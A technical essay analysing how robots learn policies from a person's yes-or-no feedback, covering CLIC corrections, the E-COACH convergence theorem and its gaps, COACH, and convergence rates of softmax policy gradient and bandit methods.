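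The performance-difference identity from the previous section explains the lost reward. Each wait in cell 1 loses about 0.0729, which the person may reasonably overlook, but the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 10, so waiting forever loses 10 × 0.0729 = 0.729. If no acceptable action loses any reward on the hidden task, the total loss is zero for any combination of them. A person can therefore guard against this loss by saying "yes" only to actions that are as good as the best one, or by judging whole episodes, where endless waiting would be obvious.

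A "yes" also doesn't show which other actions are acceptable. This matters little if the robot only needs one action that works in each state, but more if it must use what it learned in one situation to act in another. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this in one-step tasks, where each question has at most ℓ correct answers and the learner needs to give only one. The learner is given a collection of possible answer keys that includes the true one. During training, it receives either all the correct answers to each question, a "yes" or "no" to its own guess, or one correct answer that a demonstrator picks.

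When the number of possible answers, K, is finite, they prove that a collection is learnable from "yes" and "no" exactly when it is learnable from complete sets of correct answers. Their bound on the number of training questions is K times as large for yes-or-no feedback, because a random guess tests any particular answer only one time in K.

Learning from demonstrations can be much worse than learning from yes-or-no feedback, as one of the paper's examples shows. Each question has three possible answers. Every possible answer key but one accepts answer 1 to all questions, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The remaining key accepts 2 and 3 to all questions and never accepts 1. A learner with yes-or-no feedback guesses 1 on the first question, and can then keep answering 1 if told "yes" or always answer 2 if told "no". But if a demonstrator never shows answer 1, the demonstrations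 fit both kinds of key, and no number of them will settle whether 1 is correct.

Even when demonstrations are enough, the number required can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of yes-or-no answers required grows roughly like 1/ε. But because of the constants, the lower bound that Hanneke and colleagues prove for ℓ = 2 exceeds 1/ε only when the error rate ε is below about 1 in 37,000.

When only one action is right, a demonstration is always at least as informative as a "no", so this result reverses the usual order. It also appears to conflict with *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, where actions generated by the teacher were the better source. But in the distillation problem, the teacher's actions are samples of the behaviour that the learner has to copy. In the three-answer example, the demonstrator can pick among correct answers in any pattern, so the choice gives no information about the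 answers left out.

### Speeds, angles and other continuous actions

If the desired action is a speed of exactly 0.30 and the robot draws its speed from a continuous range, the probability of an exact match is zero. The answer is "no" every time, so all such policies earn the same reward and the robot learns nothing. Wang and colleagues expect a 1-or-0 reward to fail with continuous actions for this reason, so they use a graded reward. One neural network with fixed random weights converts each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the expert's pairs. The second network's error L tends to be small for pairs like the expert's and larger elsewhere, so they set the reward to exp(−σL) for some constant σ. A person who can only say "yes" or "no" cannot provide such a score.

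A simpler fix is to accept any action within a tolerance of the desired one. Several actions then become acceptable, so small losses can again add up. The fix also works poorly when an action has many components. If each component runs from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.05 either way, a random guess is accepted one time in ten when the action has one component, but one time in ten million when it has seven.

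Feedback with more content than a "no" can narrow the search faster. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes CLIC, a method in which a teacher corrects the robot. The teacher gives either the action the robot should have taken or just a direction in which to change the action it took. CLIC works out a set of actions consistent with the correction and trains the policy to choose from that set rather than copy the corrected action.

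In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the teacher's suggestion than to what the robot did. Suppose the target speed is 0.30, the teacher stays silent when the robot is within 0.2 of it, and "slower" or "faster" means a change of 0.2.

- The robot tries 0.80 and hears "slower". The suggestion is 0.60, so speeds up to 0.70 remain.
- It tries 0.05 and hears "faster". The suggestion is 0.25, so speeds below 0.15 drop out.
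- It tries 0.55 and hears "slower". The suggestion is 0.35, so speeds above 0.45 drop out.

The remaining range, 0.15 to 0.45, lies within the teacher's tolerance. With more components, CLIC combines many such cuts into a roughly cone-shaped region that opens in the direction of the correction. If the teacher gives a complete action, CLIC can use a ball around that action instead.

Li and colleagues give a proof that the intersection of these sets shrinks until it contains only optimal actions. The proof covers a single state in which the optimal actions form one connected region, and it does not show how fast the intersection shrinks. It assumes that the policy always gives the current intersection positive probability, that the teacher has a positive chance of correcting any suboptimal action the robot tries, and that each correction's set contains at least one optimal action.

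These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose all speeds from 0.25 to 0.35 are optimal. One correction might leave only speeds up to 0.27, and another only speeds from 0.33 up. Both sets contain optimal speeds but they don't overlap, which contradicts the claim in the proof that the intersection never becomes empty. The intersection does stay nonempty if all the sets share an optimal action, as they automatically do when only one action is optimal. The first condition is also too weak, because a policy can give the intersection as a whole positive probability and still never try the bad actions in one part of it, so those actions are never removed.

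The argument works, except perhaps for a leftover of zero volume, if three conditions hold. First, the policy's probability density stays above some fixed level throughout the intersection. Second, the chance of a correction also stays above a fixed level. Third, each correction removes a neighbourhood of fixed size around the robot's action. The basic rule meets the third condition. With a step of 0.2, it removes everything within 0.1 of the action.

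In simulation, Li and colleagues had a scripted teacher train robots on four tasks, such as fitting a nut onto a peg or lifting an object with two arms. The teacher gave feedback at most every second step, and only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than 0.2. With exact corrections, CLIC succeeded in 95% of trials with cones and 97% with balls. Diffusion policy, a strong method that copies each corrected action, succeeded in 96%. When the corrections contained random noise, CLIC with cones succeeded in 91% of trials, while diffusion policy fell to 34%. Li and colleagues chose wider cones for the noisy runs, so CLIC benefited from their advance knowledge of the noise.

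When corrections gave only a direction, CLIC with cones reached a 93% success rate, and D-COACH, an older method for this kind of feedback, reached 39%. (D-COACH is a different algorithm from MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH.) CLIC with balls failed every time, because a small ball around a small step usually leaves out the optimal action, which violates the third condition. A test on the nut-and-peg task supports this explanation. When the teacher's directions were off by 45 degrees, success dropped once the cone's opening angle was below 90 degrees, where the cone can miss the optimal action.

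Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a human teacher. In one task, the arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. From ten difficult starting positions, CLIC succeeded eight times, diffusion policy three times and an older copying method once. In another task, after 74 minutes of training with directional corrections, the arm caught a swinging ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and within two attempts every time.

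These results do not apply to yes-or-no answers. A single directional correction can rule out about half of the remaining actions, whereas a "no" rules out only the actions within the tolerance of the one the robot tried, which is a tiny part of the space when an action has seven components. A "yes" immediately narrows the search to a small region, but CLIC does not use approval, and Li and colleagues suggest adding it in future work.

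## What does the E-COACH convergence theorem prove?

In a process that never ends, a deterministic target policy earns the most reward in the match MDP. Shah and colleagues claim that their learning algorithm, E-COACH, finds this policy. Their proof shows only that E-COACH's average update points in the direction that raises the match reward fastest. In a small example below, that direction leads away from the target policy.

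### The algorithm line by line

E-COACH, short for "episodic COACH", is a policy-gradient method. Its policy is randomised, with probabilities that depend on a list of parameters θ, which the algorithm adjusts as it receives answers. A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives the corridor robot one parameter for each move in each cell, 15 in all. In each cell, the robot picks a move with probability proportional to the exponential of that move's parameter. The algorithm runs as follows.

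1. Set all parameters to 0. The softmax robot then picks its three moves with equal probability.
2. At the start of each episode, set the eligibility trace e to 0. The trace is a running sum that records which actions the robot has taken so far.
3. At step t, draw an action a_t from the current policy, then observe the next state and the person's answer f_{t+1}.
4. Add the score of the action to the trace: e ← e + ∇π(s_t, a_t)/π(s_t, a_t).
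5. Move the parameters: θ ← θ + α · γ^t · e · f_{t+1}, where α is the step size.
6. Repeat from line 3 until the episode ends, then return to line 2.

The score is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. For the softmax robot, its entries are 1 − π(s, a) for the chosen move, −π(s, b) for each other move b in the same cell, and 0 for every move in other cells.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The robot starts in cell 3, moves left and gets a "no". The trace now holds +2/3 for moving left in cell 3 and −1/3 for each of the other two moves there. A "no" counts as 0, so the parameters don't change. In cell 2, the robot moves right and gets a "yes". The trace gains +2/3 for moving right in cell 2, and the parameters change by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the whole trace. This raises the preferences for moving right in cell 2 and moving left in cell 3 by 0.06 each, even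 though moving left in cell 3 was a mistake.

The trace gives the mistake credit for a later "yes" because earlier moves may have helped bring the robot to a good place. At the start of training, these side effects cancel out on average because a robot that moves at random gets a "yes" one time in three wherever it is. The later answers therefore favour no move in cell 3, while the immediate answer favours moving right.

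### Why the average update follows the gradient

Shah and colleagues state their Theorem 1 for task rewards, but the calculation works for any feedback that depends only on the state and the action, including match feedback. Write g_t for the score at step t and suppose that θ doesn't change until the episode ends. The total change in θ over steps 0 to L is then

α Σ_τ γ^τ f_{τ+1} (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_τ).

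Each answer multiplies the scores of all the actions up to that point. Grouping the terms by action instead of by answer gives

α Σ_t γ^t g_t G_t, where G_t = f_{t+1} + γf_{t+2} + γ²f_{t+3} + …

For example, if the answers in a three-step episode are "no", "yes" and "yes", the first expression is α[γ(g₀ + g₁) + γ²(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)]. The second is α[g₀(γ + γ²) + γg₁(1 + γ) + γ²g₂], which equals the first.

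The second expression is the update of REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method. After the episode ends, REINFORCE computes the discounted reward G_t that followed each action and moves the parameters by αγ^t g_t G_t. With θ fixed, the two algorithms therefore make the same total change in every episode, not just on average. E-COACH's practical advantage is that it stores only the trace, not the whole episode.

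The average of G_t, given the state and action at step t, is the action-value Q^π(s_t, a_t). The expected update is therefore α times

Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a),

where d^π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. By the policy gradient theorem, a classical result, this is the gradient of the expected discounted reward.

Shah and colleagues allow the time L at which the episode stops to be the moment when the agent reaches its goal, a time chosen in advance, or infinity. If the trainer always stops after the same number of steps, the update follows the gradient of the reward up to that point, and the target is still the best policy because every policy gets the same number of answers. If the episode stops at the goal, the detours described in the previous section can earn more reward than the target, so the optimality proof behind Theorem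 3 no longer holds.

If the episode never ends, the robot practically stops learning, because γ^t shrinks faster than the trace can grow. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, all the answers after step 100 combined can change any parameter of the softmax robot by at most about 0.003. Match feedback therefore suits E-COACH best when the task has no end of its own but the trainer restarts the robot at fixed intervals.

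### The step missing from Theorem 3

Shah and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. At a local optimum, no small change in the parameters increases the expected reward. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but some small changes would increase the expected reward. Shah and colleagues mention research on policy-gradient methods that escape saddle points, but those results require modifications that E-COACH doesn't include, as well as extra assumptions about the rewards. An algorithm that escapes saddle points can still end at a poor local optimum.

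Theorem 3 states that E-COACH converges under match feedback. Its proof constructs the match MDP, shows that the target policy is optimal there, and then applies Theorem 2. But Theorem 2 assumes that E-COACH has already come close to an optimal policy for the feedback. Shah and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the proof of Theorem 1, which allows for local optima and saddle points that may be far from the target. The paper does not show that the learner would get from such a point to the neighbourhood of the target.

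Theorem 2 also requires every policy that is optimal for the feedback to be optimal for the original task. The proof of Theorem 3 includes the claim that this condition holds, but the original task there is an MDP "without any specific reward function". The condition makes sense only if we assume that the target policy is optimal for whatever the person wants.

The two theorems therefore show only that, under idealised conditions, E-COACH follows the gradient of the match reward, and that if it ends near the optimum, it has nearly learned the target.

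### A junction where the gradient leads away from the target

The missing step matters because E-COACH can settle on the wrong behaviour even if every answer is correct and the policy can represent the target. Suppose a robot starts each episode at a junction with two exits. The target policy takes the left exit into a workshop and stays there. At each step in the workshop, the robot has five actions to choose from, and the target always picks the same one. The right exit leads to a cupboard where the robot can only wait, so the target would wait there too.

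The policy has a single parameter, θ, the strength of its preference for the target's action at the junction and in the workshop. All other actions have preference 0. If θ is large, the robot follows the target almost perfectly. At θ = 0, where E-COACH starts, the robot takes the left exit half the time and picks the target's action in the workshop one time in five.

Let p be the probability of taking the left exit and q the probability of a match in the workshop. With γ = 0.9, the expected match reward is

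p(1 + 9q) + 9(1 − p).

This is 5.9 at θ = 0, where its slope is about −0.83, so the average update lowers θ. As θ falls, the robot takes the right exit more often, and its expected reward approaches 9. The target policy's expected reward is 10, but to reach it θ would first have to rise past 0.56, where the reward dips to about 5.65. Restarting the robot every 50 steps barely changes the slope. When the updates are small, the robot typically learns to head for the cupboard, where it gets a "yes" at every step and does none of the work the person wanted.

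Sharing one parameter between two rooms makes this failure permanent. If the robot has separate parameters for each action in each room, it keeps learning in the workshop whenever it goes there, and very small updates along the exact gradient eventually reach the target. But before then, the probability of taking the left exit falls from one in two to about one in 1,700.

### Other idealised conditions

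The argument for Theorem 1 keeps θ fixed during an episode, but the algorithm changes it at every step. The trace therefore comes to mix scores from several slightly different policies, and the robot's behaviour changes during the episode. The difference is small if α is small enough, and it disappears if the algorithm accumulates its updates and applies them when the episode ends.

E-COACH also uses a constant step size, α. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) summarises the usual guarantee for updates that equal the gradient only on average. The gradient converges to zero if the expected reward is bounded and smooth, and the step sizes and noise meet suitable conditions. The step sizes must usually shrink over time, slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. A constant α violates this condition, so the standard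 theorem doesn't cover E-COACH, though E-COACH may still converge.

Shah and colleagues rely for convergence on *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, which allows a constant step size only under stringent conditions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) list these conditions in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* for policies with a separate parameter for every action in every state. The learner must know the transition probabilities and rewards so that it can compute exact gradients, and every state must have a positive chance of being the starting state. For softmax policies, the step size is (1 − γ)³/8, or 0.000125 when γ = 0.9. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call learning at this pace impractically slow. E-COACH, by contrast, learns from single episodes without knowing the transition probabilities, and its analysis uses a single starting state.

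Shah and colleagues assume that the trainer is consistent and answers at every step. Silence has the same effect as a "no", since both enter the update as 0. They also don't specify exactly what converges. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so no finite θ reproduces a deterministic target. At best, the policy approaches the target as the parameters grow without limit, and some chance of a mismatch remains at every finite time. The paper gives no rate at which that chance falls.

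### What the original COACH does differently

The basic COACH update has no trace. MacGlashan and colleagues multiply the score of the latest action by the feedback and a step size, and argue that this converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the action-value or the advantage. A match answer is neither, because it leaves out the action's future consequences. Their real-time version adds a trace so that feedback can also affect earlier actions.

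Real-time COACH multiplies the trace by a number λ at each step before adding the new score. It also links each answer to an action a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for human reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues set this delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary praise and criticism they set λ to 0.95, so an action from one second earlier keeps about a fifth of its weight. For a stronger reward they used 0.9999, so an action keeps about 83% of its weight after a minute.

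E-COACH has no λ and no delay, and it multiplies each answer by γ^t, which COACH doesn't do. To see what this changes, hold θ fixed again and ignore the delay. COACH's total update over an episode is

α Σ_t g_t (f_{t+1} + λf_{t+2} + λ²f_{t+3} + …).

Inside the brackets, λ acts as a discount factor. If λ = γ, the only difference from E-COACH is the missing γ^t in front of g_t, which would give later actions in the episode less weight.

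An older policy-gradient algorithm, GPOMDP, uses the same kind of trace with a decay factor β. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) explains that a small β makes the gradient estimates less noisy but more biased, while a β close to 1 makes them noisier but less biased. GPOMDP keeps its parameters fixed while it estimates the gradient, which avoids the problem of parameters changing within an episode.

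Shah and colleagues argue that COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and can therefore learn the wrong policy. They illustrate this with five states in a row. The agent starts in the middle. If it goes left, it collects 4 and then 10. If it goes right, it collects 10 and then 0. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, right is better by 10 to 9, but an agent that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

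The example shows that COACH can go wrong when λ doesn't match the task's discount factor. It doesn't show the effect of the missing γ^t, because the only choice that matters is at step 0, where γ^t = 1. COACH always goes left with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.5 it compares 9 with 10 and goes right. If λ equals γ, COACH picks the same direction as E-COACH.

### Does COACH fail under match feedback?

The reason COACH converges to a poor policy with task rewards doesn't apply to match feedback, although Shah and colleagues claim that COACH fails there "for the same reason." In the five-state example, the best policy depends on the discount factor. In a match MDP that never ends, the target is the best policy for every discount factor, so using the wrong one doesn't change which policy is best. The target is best even for λ = 1 if all episodes have the same length, because COACH then follows the gradient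 of the total number of matches, and the target gets a match at every step.

The missing γ^t doesn't make the claim true when each action in each state has its own parameter. Laroche and Tachet des Combes study updates of the form Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a), where the weights d(s) need not be the discounted visits. They prove that such updates, with exact action-values, reach an optimal policy if each state's weights, multiplied by the step sizes, add up to infinity over time. The result covers weights with and without γ^t. In the match MDP the optimal policy is the target, so an idealised COACH that meets the condition learns the target.

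The condition can fail under any weighting if a policy stops visiting some states too quickly, but the factor γ^t makes it harder to meet for states that the robot reaches late. With γ = 0.9, E-COACH counts an answer at step 50 about 0.005 times as much as an answer at step 0, whereas COACH gives both the same weight. At γ = 0, E-COACH learns only from the first answer in each episode, so if the corridor robot always starts in cell 3, it never learns what to do in cell 4.

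COACH is harder to defend when states share parameters. Nota and Thomas prove that without the outer γ^t, the expected update need not be the gradient of any function. In one of their examples, a single parameter sets the probability of action a₁ in every state, and the discount factor γ is 0. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and the alternative gives −1. In the second state, a₁ gives −2 and the alternative gives 2, but a₁ later leads to a reward of 100 and the alternative to −100. The second state lowers the parameter twice as much as the first raises it, so the agent learns never to choose a₁. This is the worst possible policy, with or without discounting. With the correct update, which counts only the first state when γ = 0, the agent learns to choose a₁.

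This failure requires rewards that conflict between states. If a trainer wants a₁ everywhere and gives match feedback, the rewards in every state push the parameter up, and the same update learns the target. Match feedback can still create a conflict through future rewards if λ is above 0, or if the policy can't represent the target. For example, if the robot's sensors can't distinguish two cells in which the target acts differently, the weights determine which cell the policy gets right.

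At the junction, COACH does better than E-COACH. With λ = 0.9 and episodes of 50 steps, the junction still pushes θ down, with a slope of about −1.5, because matches are easy to get at the cupboard. But the answers from the workshop now count in full and contribute about 3.9, compared with 0.7 in E-COACH. The total slope at θ = 0 is about +2.4 and stays positive as θ grows, so the robot learns the target. This example refutes the claim that COACH must do badly under match feedback because it lacks γ^t, though it doesn't show that COACH is the better algorithm in general.

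### The grid experiment

Shah and colleagues ran E-COACH on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, alongside TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action-values. Each agent trained for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. They ran ten copies of each agent and plotted the average reward under each of three types of feedback: task rewards, match feedback and advantage feedback. They report that E-COACH and Q-learning maximised reward in all three settings. TAMER did badly with task rewards and had some difficulty with advantage feedback, but they report no trouble with match feedback.

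This is evidence that E-COACH can learn from match feedback in a simple environment, even with updates during the episode. It is weak evidence for convergence in general, because an easy grid may not contain anything like the junction. Shah and colleagues don't report the discount factor, the step size, the form of the policy or how much the ten runs varied. They mention no human trainers, so a program presumably supplied the feedback.

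The missing discount factor matters because if γ was above about 0.618 and reaching the goal ended an episode, detours would have earned more match reward than the target, as in the corridor. A high average reward would then not show that the agent had learned the target, unless the plotted reward came from the task. Shah and colleagues don't specify which reward they plotted under match feedback.

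The experiment also gives little evidence about efficiency. A single run could use up to 150 × 1,000 = 150,000 answers. If the grid had four possible moves per cell, an agent that remembered every answer would make at most 300 wrong moves. The comparison doesn't include the original COACH, so the paper has no experimental support for the claim that the original COACH performs poorly under match feedback.

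## How fast do reinforcement-learning algorithms reach the target?

If every action in every state has its own parameter, gradient ascent on the match reward eventually reaches the target policy. The theorems that guarantee this allow it to take a very long time, largely because of the discount factor. Q-learning and TAMER can need far fewer answers because they store an estimate for each action instead of gradually adjusting probabilities.

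### Convergence with a table of scores

The softmax policy from the previous section has a table with one score θ(s, a) for each action in each state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that gradient ascent on such a table converges to an optimal policy under conditions that include exact gradients and a positive chance of starting in every state. In a match MDP that never ends, that policy is the target. The theorem does not include a convergence rate for this method.

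Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, found a rate under the same conditions. With step size (1 − γ)³/8, the shortfall after n updates is at most

16 · S · M² / (c² · (1 − γ)⁶ · μ · n).

Here μ is the smallest starting probability of any state. M is the largest ratio, over all states, of the discounted share of time the target policy spends in a state to that state's starting probability. The constant c is the lowest probability the learner gives to the right action in any state at any point in training. Nobody knows c in advance, and the theorem guarantees only that it is above 0.

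For the corridor, suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is equally likely to start in each of the five cells. Then μ = 0.2, M is about 4.1, and c is at most 1/3 because the robot initially chooses at random among three moves. To guarantee at most 0.1 discounted mismatches, or a weighted 1% of steps, the formula requires at least 600 billion updates. Dividing by (1 − γ)⁶ alone multiplies this bound by a million. Following the gradient directly gives only a few hundred thousand updates.

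### The one-step case in numbers

A single state with γ = 0 shows where the time goes. By the policy gradient theorem, each score changes at the rate

d · π(s, a) · A(s, a),

where d is the state's weight and A is the advantage. Let p be the probability of the right action, and let the K − 1 wrong actions be equally likely. The expected match reward is p, so the right action has advantage 1 − p and each wrong one has advantage −p.

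- The right action's score rises at the rate d · p(1 − p).
- Each wrong action has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), so its score falls at the rate d · p(1 − p)/(K − 1).
- The difference between the two scores therefore grows at the rate d · p(1 − p) · K/(K − 1).
- In a softmax policy, p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit by which that difference grows.

Multiplying the last two rates gives

dp/dt = d · p²(1 − p)² · K/(K − 1),

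where time t is the step size times the number of updates. With K = 10 and d = 1, it takes about 24 time units for p to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and about 85 more for it to reach 0.99. The next step, to 0.999, takes about 810.

The factor p² causes a slow start. A robot that starts by picking at random among K actions needs about 12 time units to reach p = ½ if K = 10, and about 107 if K = 100. If there are ten actions and earlier training has left the right one with a probability of 0.001, the robot needs about 900 units to get back to the chance level of 0.1. The factor (1 − p)² causes a slow finish, because it makes the error 1 − p eventually shrink like 1/t. Both delays are inversely proportional to the state's weight d, so a state with a hundredth of the weight takes a hundred times as long.

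The proof by Mei and colleagues for one-state problems follows the same logic. For match rewards, the length of the gradient is at least p(1 − p). With step size 2/5, each update lowers the error by at least a fifth of the squared length. If p never falls below c, then 1/(1 − p) grows by at least c²/5 per update, and the error after n updates is at most 5/(c²n). A robot that starts with equal probabilities has c = 1/K, so the bound becomes 5K²/n. With ten actions, this guarantees an error of at most 1% after 50,000 updates, while the equation above gives about 270 updates. Mei and colleagues also prove that for any step size up to 1 and large n, the error is at least Δ²/(6n), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best action. For match rewards Δ = 1, so with these step sizes the error cannot shrink faster than 1/n.

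Match rewards also avoid the delay that a second-best action can cause. Mei and colleagues simulate three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the learner first shifts towards the second action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the rewards were 1, 0 and 0, the probability of the first action would reach 0.9 after 150 to 200 updates from the same start.

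### Faster updates

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that an action's score can rise quickly even when its probability is small. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, it comes within ε of the optimal value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states and actions or the starting distribution. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 updates instead of 600 billion.

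Another approach is to add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, with a weight τ known as the temperature. Mei and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks exponentially. The learner converges to a slightly randomised policy, though, and not to the target. In a match MDP that never ends, we can work out that policy exactly. Every state has the same optimal value once the bonus is included, so the future doesn't affect the choice between actions, and the right action has probability

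e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + K − 1)

in every state and for every γ. With K = 10, this is 99.96% for τ = 0.1 but only 23% for τ = 1. A low temperature therefore makes the final policy nearly correct, but it weakens the guarantee on speed, which depends on the smallest probability that the learner gives to any action.

All these rates assume exact gradients, so they measure how long the computation takes, not how much feedback a person must give. The assumption matters especially for match feedback. In the one-step case, the exact gradient is positive for the right action and negative for all others, so a learner that has it can identify the right action before its first update.

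### Exponential time, and the look-ahead trap

In tasks with many steps, the constant c can be tiny. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct an MDP with at most three actions per state on which the method takes at least

(C₁/α) · S^(2^(C₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average error down to 0.07, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed positive constants and α is the step size. The conditions look favourable. The gradients are exact, the policy starts out random, and every state is equally likely to be the starting state. The theorem applies when γ is above 0.96, S is at least of order (1 − γ)⁻⁶ and α is below (1 − γ)²/5.

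The MDP is a chain in which, if one main state takes *t* updates, the main state two places later takes roughly *t*^1.5. Ignoring constants, if one takes 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

Li and colleagues did not prove this for match rewards. They designed the rewards in their chain to make learning slow. In a match MDP, the target policy determines all the rewards, and the gap between right and wrong actions is exactly 1 under optimal behaviour. But a half-trained robot doesn't behave optimally and can still face a milder version of the problem.

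Suppose γ = 0.9 and the right action leads to states where the robot matches the target only 10% of the time. Those states are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the right action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. States where the robot already matches the target every time are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a wrong action that leads to them is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gradient therefore raises the score of the wrong action until the robot improves in the states that follow the right action, which it now visits less often.

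The junction in the previous section had this structure. With separate parameters, the probability of taking the correct exit fell to about one in 1,700 before it recovered. By the one-step equation with K = 2, climbing from there back to one half takes about 860 time units, even after the robot has mastered the workshop, while going from one half to 0.9 takes less than 7. The recovery is slow mainly because an action that the robot has almost stopped taking produces almost no gradient.

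### Choosing γ for speed

The trap disappears if γ is below ½. The right action is always worth at least 1, because it earns a match now and future rewards can't be negative. A wrong action earns nothing now and at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) later, which is less than 1 when γ < ½. The right action therefore has the highest value in every state, however badly the robot behaves elsewhere, so exact gradient updates always raise its score. The gap between the values of the right action and any wrong one is at least 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is 2/3 for γ = 0.25. For γ = 0, the gap is exactly 1.

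The target policy is optimal in a never-ending match MDP for every γ, so the person can choose γ = 0 and the target policy will still be optimal. For the corridor with equal starting probabilities, Mei and colleagues' formula then gives 360,000 updates for a 1% error rate instead of 600 billion, and the one-step equation gives about 3,000. Much of the improvement comes from the step size, which can be a thousand times larger under the theorem.

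The algorithm must still learn from the whole episode, which E-COACH doesn't do at γ = 0. It can do so by treating each step as a separate one-step problem and weighting every answer equally, as the basic COACH update does. Each state in the table then follows the one-step equation, where d is how often that state is visited.

A high discount factor is useful when the reward for a good action arrives late. With match feedback the reward arrives immediately, so looking ahead adds information about the robot's mistakes in other states, which is irrelevant to what the target does in the current state.

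### From exact gradients to actual answers

A real robot tries one action at a time and gets one answer. For a single state, the sampled softmax gradient adds α(1 − p) to the score of the right action after a "yes" and lowers every other score. A "no" counts as 0, so it changes no scores.

If the answers are truthful, this rule learns the target with any fixed step size. A wrong action never gets a "yes", so p never falls and the robot keeps choosing the right action. Each time, that action's score rises by α(1 − p). If p levelled off below 1, these increases would add up to infinity while the other scores only fell, which would push p to 1. So p approaches 1 with probability 1. The same argument works for every state the robot keeps visiting, as long as γ = 0 and each state has its own scores.

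For small α, the one-step equation also predicts how many answers this takes. With ten actions and α = 0.1, the robot needs about 240 answers to reach p = 0.9, and about 120 of these are "no". Reaching 0.99 takes about 850 more answers and adds about 22 mistakes. Each further tenfold reduction in the error adds about 21 mistakes, so the number of mistakes grows without limit, but only logarithmically. A robot that remembers every "no" makes at most nine mistakes in the same state.

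A larger step size narrows the difference. With α = 10, the first "yes" raises p from 0.1 to 0.9996. The robot makes nine mistakes on average before that first "yes" and very few afterwards.

The published theorems for sampled gradients give weaker guarantees because they allow for random rewards. They cover one-state problems, called bandits, and bound the regret, which is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. Under truthful match feedback, the regret is the number of mistakes. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence with any constant step size, but it assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. With match feedback and three or more actions, all the wrong actions tie at 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper leaves ties as an open question, which the argument above settles for truthful match feedback.

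*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) allows ties. For match rewards, it requires a step size α ≤ 1/(120 · log(nK)), and the expected number of mistakes in n steps is then at most of order K · log(K) · log(n)/α. This guarantee is of little practical use for runs of moderate length. With ten actions and 10,000 steps, α can be at most about 0.0007, and the robot's chance of choosing the right action would rise from 10% to only about 24% by the end. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also proves logarithmic regret in a continuous-time model, for small step sizes and with ties allowed between wrong actions.

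The closer the second-best action comes to the best, the smaller the step size has to be. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) also uses continuous time and studies a problem with a best action, one near-optimal action and many bad ones. The scores of the two good actions rise together at first, and random fluctuations can decide which one the policy settles on. Regret grows in proportion to n unless α is at most of the order of the squared gap between the expected rewards of those two actions. This result doesn't apply to match rewards, because they have no near-optimal wrong action.

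*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about the role of noise. Its simulations used two actions with average rewards of 0.1 and 0, and each reward was either +1 or −1. After 20,000 steps, 0.06% of runs had done worse than random choice when α was half the gap between the two averages, compared with 15.5% when α was five times the gap. A few unlucky early rewards can make the better action so unlikely to be chosen that the learner hardly tries it again.

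Baudry and colleagues also analyse a problem without noise, in which the best action always gives 0 and all others give the same negative reward. They prove that the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically for any fixed step size. Setting the negative reward to −1 gives the 0/−1 coding of match feedback. Under this coding the robot learns from a "no", and each "no" divides the odds of the wrong action, relative to the right one, by at least e^α, so with α = 10 the robot will seldom repeat a mistake.

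For noisy rewards where the best action's average reward exceeds every other action's by the same gap Δ, their condition holds if α · e^(2α) < 2Δ/(K + 2), where α is the step size and K is the number of actions. If a person answers wrongly one time in ten, the average match reward is 0.9 for the right action and 0.1 for the others, so Δ = 0.8. With ten actions, α = 0.1 meets the condition. This is more than a hundred times the step size that Lattimore's general theorem allows over 10,000 steps.

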